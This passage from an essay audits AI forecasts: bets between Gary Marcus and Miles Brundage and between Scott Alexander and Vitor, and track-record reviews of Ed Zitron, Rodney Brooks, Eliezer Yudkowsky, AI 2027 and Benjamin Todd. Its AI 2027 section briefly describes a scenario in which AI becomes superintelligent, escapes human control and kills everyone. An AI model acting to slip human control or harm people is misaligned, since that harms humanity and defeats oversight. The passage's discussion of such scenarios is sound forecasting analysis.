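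The main obstacle in the programming task is the requirement that the code have no bugs. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from March 2026, cites agents that wrote, though "not perfectly", a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916. According to *AI 170 lack of executive order*, a news roundup, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan investigated and found that the claim had a little truth in it but was mostly publicity, since the prompt ran to thousands of lines. The roundup also mentions a lawyer who had given up on language models because of hallucinations but was won over by GPT-5.5 Pro, though one lawyer's opinion is weak evidence for the legal task.

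The evidence on creative writing is less direct. *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's attempt to forecast when AI could write, from a one-paragraph prompt, a ten-hour text adventure as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*. Two AI models were asked to grade this in mid-2026, and both rated it "pretty clearly not met". The test concerns a game rather than a novel or screenplay, but all three must be original and stay good for hours.

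Mathematics provides the best case for the discovery task. In March 2025 Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt was to be the judge. He conceded in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, after OpenAI announced new results on ten open questions. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he said had turned out to be "definitely not true".

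OpenAI released a much broader set of mathematical results in October. Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. He thought the system might be a step toward AGI, or might only be a clever use of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The missing procedure matters to the bet mainly because the discovery must involve little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage did not require the same system to make discoveries outside mathematics, though the judges may consider how general the system is.

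| Task | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it without inventing anything | The similar task for novels looks close | Marcus says models still make things up |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | Perhaps passed by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions* | The answers have to be reliable |
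| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times length and quality, without obvious hallucinations | Only indirect, from fewer hallucinations in legal work | Models still make things up |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch AI's board-game results, from before Astra |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | One lawyer's change of mind | One invented case is a failure |
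| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents wrote a browser and a C compiler | Both were imperfect |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | Nothing specific | The text-adventure forecast was not met |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Nothing specific | The text-adventure forecast was not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | OpenAI's mathematical results of August and October 2026 | Judges may not count mathematics as science, or may want to know how much people helped |
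| Translate proofs into a form a computer can check | Manifold traders gave a related task 83% for 2029 | The AI must succeed on all 20 papers |

"Approximately zero" was too low an estimate of how many tasks the judges might accept. AI already had a reasonable claim to the novel and game tasks in September, and since October it has had a strong claim to the discovery task, if mathematics counts. But Brundage needs eight tasks, so if the judges accept a discovery and AI still cannot write the book or the screenplay, he has to win all seven remaining tasks, including the bug-free code and the 20 proofs.

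### Alexander's bet on image generators

Marcus's bet with Brundage runs until the end of 2027. He also has a bet with Nathan Young on the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's driverless taxis, which is due to be settled in early 2027. In June 2025, the eight forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) gave Marcus about a 66% chance of winning. Alexander's bet with a blog commenter called Vitor, on a claim that Marcus had also made, is already over.

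In the spring of 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 made attractive pictures but often mixed up which object had which property. Marcus found that it could not reliably draw a red cube and a blue cube as described. This was a failure of compositionality, the ability to combine the meanings of parts correctly. He tweeted that "compositionality *is* the wall" and said his Nautilus essay had really been about this. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems, but Vitor thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence.

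They agreed on five prompts, according to Alexander. One asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder with a key in its beak, and another for pixel art of a farmer inside a cathedral holding a red basketball. On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt ten times to the best image generator, which Alexander would choose. He would win if at least three of the five prompts each produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. DALL-E 2 got none of the five prompts right. Alexander refused to give it credit for a farmer standing in front of the cathedral rather than inside it.

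Three months later Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts on Imagen, the company's unreleased image generator, and Alexander judged the results good enough. Marcus objected that five examples were too few to show much, and suggested that Google had misled Alexander. Alexander rejected that accusation because he had begged people to run his prompts. He granted that Marcus had made sensible points about drawing conclusions from five examples, but maintained that the pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough.

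The bet went on anyway, and in 2025 Alexander claimed victory again, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. His early claim had not changed the criteria, which were the same as in 2022, but it did show how easily someone with a stake in the result can misjudge pictures he is grading himself.

The terms were also generous to Alexander because only one of the ten pictures for each prompt had to be correct. An image generator that drew each prompt correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten, and about a 77% chance of doing so for three or more of the five prompts, which was enough to win the bet. His win counts against Vitor's prediction as they had agreed to test it, and against any claim that image generators would never draw such scenes. It doesn't settle whether image generators can draw them reliably, which was the issue Marcus raised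 about the cubes.

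## The same checks applied to other skeptics, doom forecasters and optimists

Marcus mostly forecasts what neural networks will be able to do. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public-relations firm, also forecasts how the companies that build them will fare. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer and blogger Dan Luu found Zitron generally wrong about both the technology and the companies.

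### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Luu had seen a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record, but could not tell whether its author had picked the forecasts fairly. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's forecasts, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He discarded forecasts that he thought ChatGPT had misread. This mostly helped Zitron, because the misreadings tended to make him look wrong. Luu also left out forecasts that had not come due, could not be disproved, or were almost certain to come true.

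One of Zitron's forecasts about OpenAI was almost bound to come true. The Reddit author had marked him wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu still didn't count this as a success, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. Counting it would only have padded Zitron's score, like the truisms in Marcus's list for 2025.

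Zitron did much worse when he made definite claims. He called Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025 "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow either. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and the operating profits of Google's parent company and Microsoft each grew by more than 40% over the same period. He had also argued that AI could not get much better than it was in 2024 because hallucinations were already as rare as they would ever be.

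Luu is openly scornful of Zitron, and he graded the forecasts himself. He also had to guess how confident Zitron was from Zitron's wording, and put some forecasts at 99.9999% or above. But he disclosed his investments, expected to find errors in his own post and corrected one that a reader reported. The Gemini and Meta forecasts fail whatever probability one assigns to them. Because a list from ChatGPT is not a random sample, the audit supports "generally wrong" better than any percentage. Later audits may be harder, because Zitron has said that attaching dates to forecasts "isn't super useful" and now gives fewer dates.

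### Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, has made his predictions much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explained that he had wanted to temper expectations he considered irrational.

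Most of Brooks's forecasts give a year before which something will not happen. This format tests for the mistake a skeptic is most likely to make, which is being surprised by early success, but it gives full marks to a date that turns out to be far too early. Brooks forecast that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some people called him a pessimist. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. He was right, but his date was not much of a guide to when sales would reach 30%.

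In January 2026, Brooks concluded that his forecasts had held up pretty well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Later that year he settled seven more, some of them 18 months early (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Six were correct forecasts that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028, such as robots carrying packages through the front door or helping elderly people with several tasks, including washing and getting out of bed. The seventh, that space-tourism companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was wrong.

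Waymo is the hardest case for him. He had forecast that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He put the forecast in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He had ruled out remote operators as early as January 2019, so he did not invent the condition to escape this failure. But in 2026 he relaxed it for another forecast, that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028, because he expected to be right either way. His 2032 forecast was much too pessimistic by the relaxed definition.

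He was also generous to himself about LLMs. In 2018 he predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as that thing. The timing was good, but LLMs are deep neural networks, so they are hardly beyond deep learning. And in 2021 he had classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities". But he marked his prediction of a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025 as too optimistic, though a more lenient judge might have counted it as correct.

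Brooks has scored best on predictions about how slowly physical machines reach customers, a subject he has decades of experience with. Those scores are weak evidence about whether neural networks can learn to reason.

### Garfinkel's review of Eliezer Yudkowsky

Doom forecasters have had their records checked too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that advanced AI might kill everyone. In 2022 he wrote that this was now virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel responded that June in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, arguing that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other thoughtful researchers.

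Garfinkel described his examples as "cherry-picked" and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Two of the predictions had clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he guessed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010", and by 2020 at the latest.

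In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power finding a key insight and writing an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and Garfinkel thought the following decade had favored Hanson's view. The huge data centers built since then strengthen Hanson's point about computing power, but they don't settle whether a sufficiently advanced AI could still improve itself very suddenly. Yudkowsky maintains that he did better than Hanson.

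The main critical reply was that forecasting in a new field is nothing like forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The commenter said that researchers with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim, and that many of them had since moved toward Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities. That is a good answer when the question is whether the risk is 5% or 99%, and the commenter also saw a good case that Yudkowsky is overconfident. Some of the researchers who moved toward Yudkowsky's views may have deferred to him, which makes the shift weaker evidence than it seems.

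Garfinkel later conceded that he should have explained how he found the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a bad impression and used the cases that came to mind. After commenters offered a kinder reading of one example, about an argument from decision theory, he said he might drop it. He stood by his conclusion that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. His examples show that Yudkowsky has made such errors, but not how often, because they include only failures.

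### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky did better on a forecast with a stated probability and a deadline. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, while Christiano settled on less than 8%, as he confirmed in a comment on *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* (2022). At the time, Metaculus forecasters expected it in December 2032.

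In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems. Christiano's Brier score on this question is at least 0.92², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky's is at most 0.84², or about 0.71. Both had considered the result unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should shift a reader's odds between their views of AI progress by about a factor of two in Yudkowsky's favor. This is evidence about the speed of progress, and a forecaster who is right about that can still be wrong about extinction.

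### Scoring forecasts of extinction

Nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction that came true, and a wrong one fails only when its deadline passes. Many such forecasts have a distant deadline or none. Even survival until the deadline is very weak evidence. Suppose a doom forecaster put the chance of extinction by the end of 2026 at 2%, and a skeptic put it at 0.1%. Their probabilities of survival were then 98% and 99.9%, so survival would favor the skeptic by a factor of only 1.02.

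The Forecasting Research Institute tried one way around this in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Hadshar and the institute say the design encouraged 169 forecasters to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions. But a persuasive argument can be wrong, so most scorers look at intermediate claims, such as when AI will automate programming and how quickly it will improve afterward. A wrong intermediate claim weakens the forecast that depends on it, though the later claims remain uncertain even if the earlier ones prove correct.

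*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains many claims of this kind. In it, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills everyone. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

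That figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the authors had expected the top score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The mean of all 15 forecasts is 75%, but the authors averaged by category instead because seven of the forecasts concerned computing power. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but acknowledged that one group was already true when they published it. One reader asked how they could grade their forecast about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was leading.

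*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, raised the estimate to 70–90%. The authors had dropped older forecasts, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two figures do not show how much progress sped up on the same questions. The update also reported a clear miss, because as far as the authors could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Neither grade measures whether people could control a superintelligent AI, and the scenario's path to extinction depends on their failing to do so.

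*Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) is an outside assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, four as unsettled and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

### Archives of missed deadlines

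Some collections of predictions are designed to record only failures. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Its only statuses are "closed (falsified)" and "open", so it has no category for forecasts that came true.

Skeptics' errors are also missing because a search for missed deadlines will not find them. A prediction of AGI by 2020 is wrong as soon as 2021 begins, but a claim that AI will never do something has no deadline and can only be proved wrong once AI does it. In one case, the archive supplied a deadline itself. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The archive marks this as having failed in 2021, a year the quotation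 does not mention. Such a collection is good evidence that people have often expected AI too soon, but it cannot show that they did so more often than others expected it too late.

Choosing the forecasters first reduces this problem. In an earlier audit, *Futurist predictions*, Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Judges can still disagree widely about the same forecasts. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting rapid technological progress, credit him with 86% accuracy on one set of predictions, which Luu scores at 7%.

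### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thought it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

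Some of Todd's numbers come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. He joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
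| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

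The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous open questions chosen in 2000, was about 2054. According to Todd, an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with a July 2025 forecast of such progress. Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy", and an archive of missed deadlines would not include his error.

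Todd gave a Millennium problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027. If the September result counts, his Brier score is about 0.86. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast scores 0.16. The experts' better score doesn't mean they expected the result so soon, since their question allowed thirteen more years. A fair comparison requires forecasts of the same event by the same deadline.

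Todd's errors weren't independent either. He says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong guess about the trend could therefore make a whole set of forecasts too low. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress also can't show who would forecast best if progress slowed.

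He also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now finds that people who expected less were mistaken. But he reports his own misses, including the 7%, and says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The outcomes in the table don't depend on his judgment.

The choice of questions matters more. Most of Todd's questions concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI advanced quickly. He notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Even on benchmarks, forecasters sometimes expected too much. Respondents to a 2025 survey, analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the AI Futures Project gives the actual figure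 as 81%. Someone who instead scored forecasts about household robots and driverless taxis would find many more that expected progress too soon.
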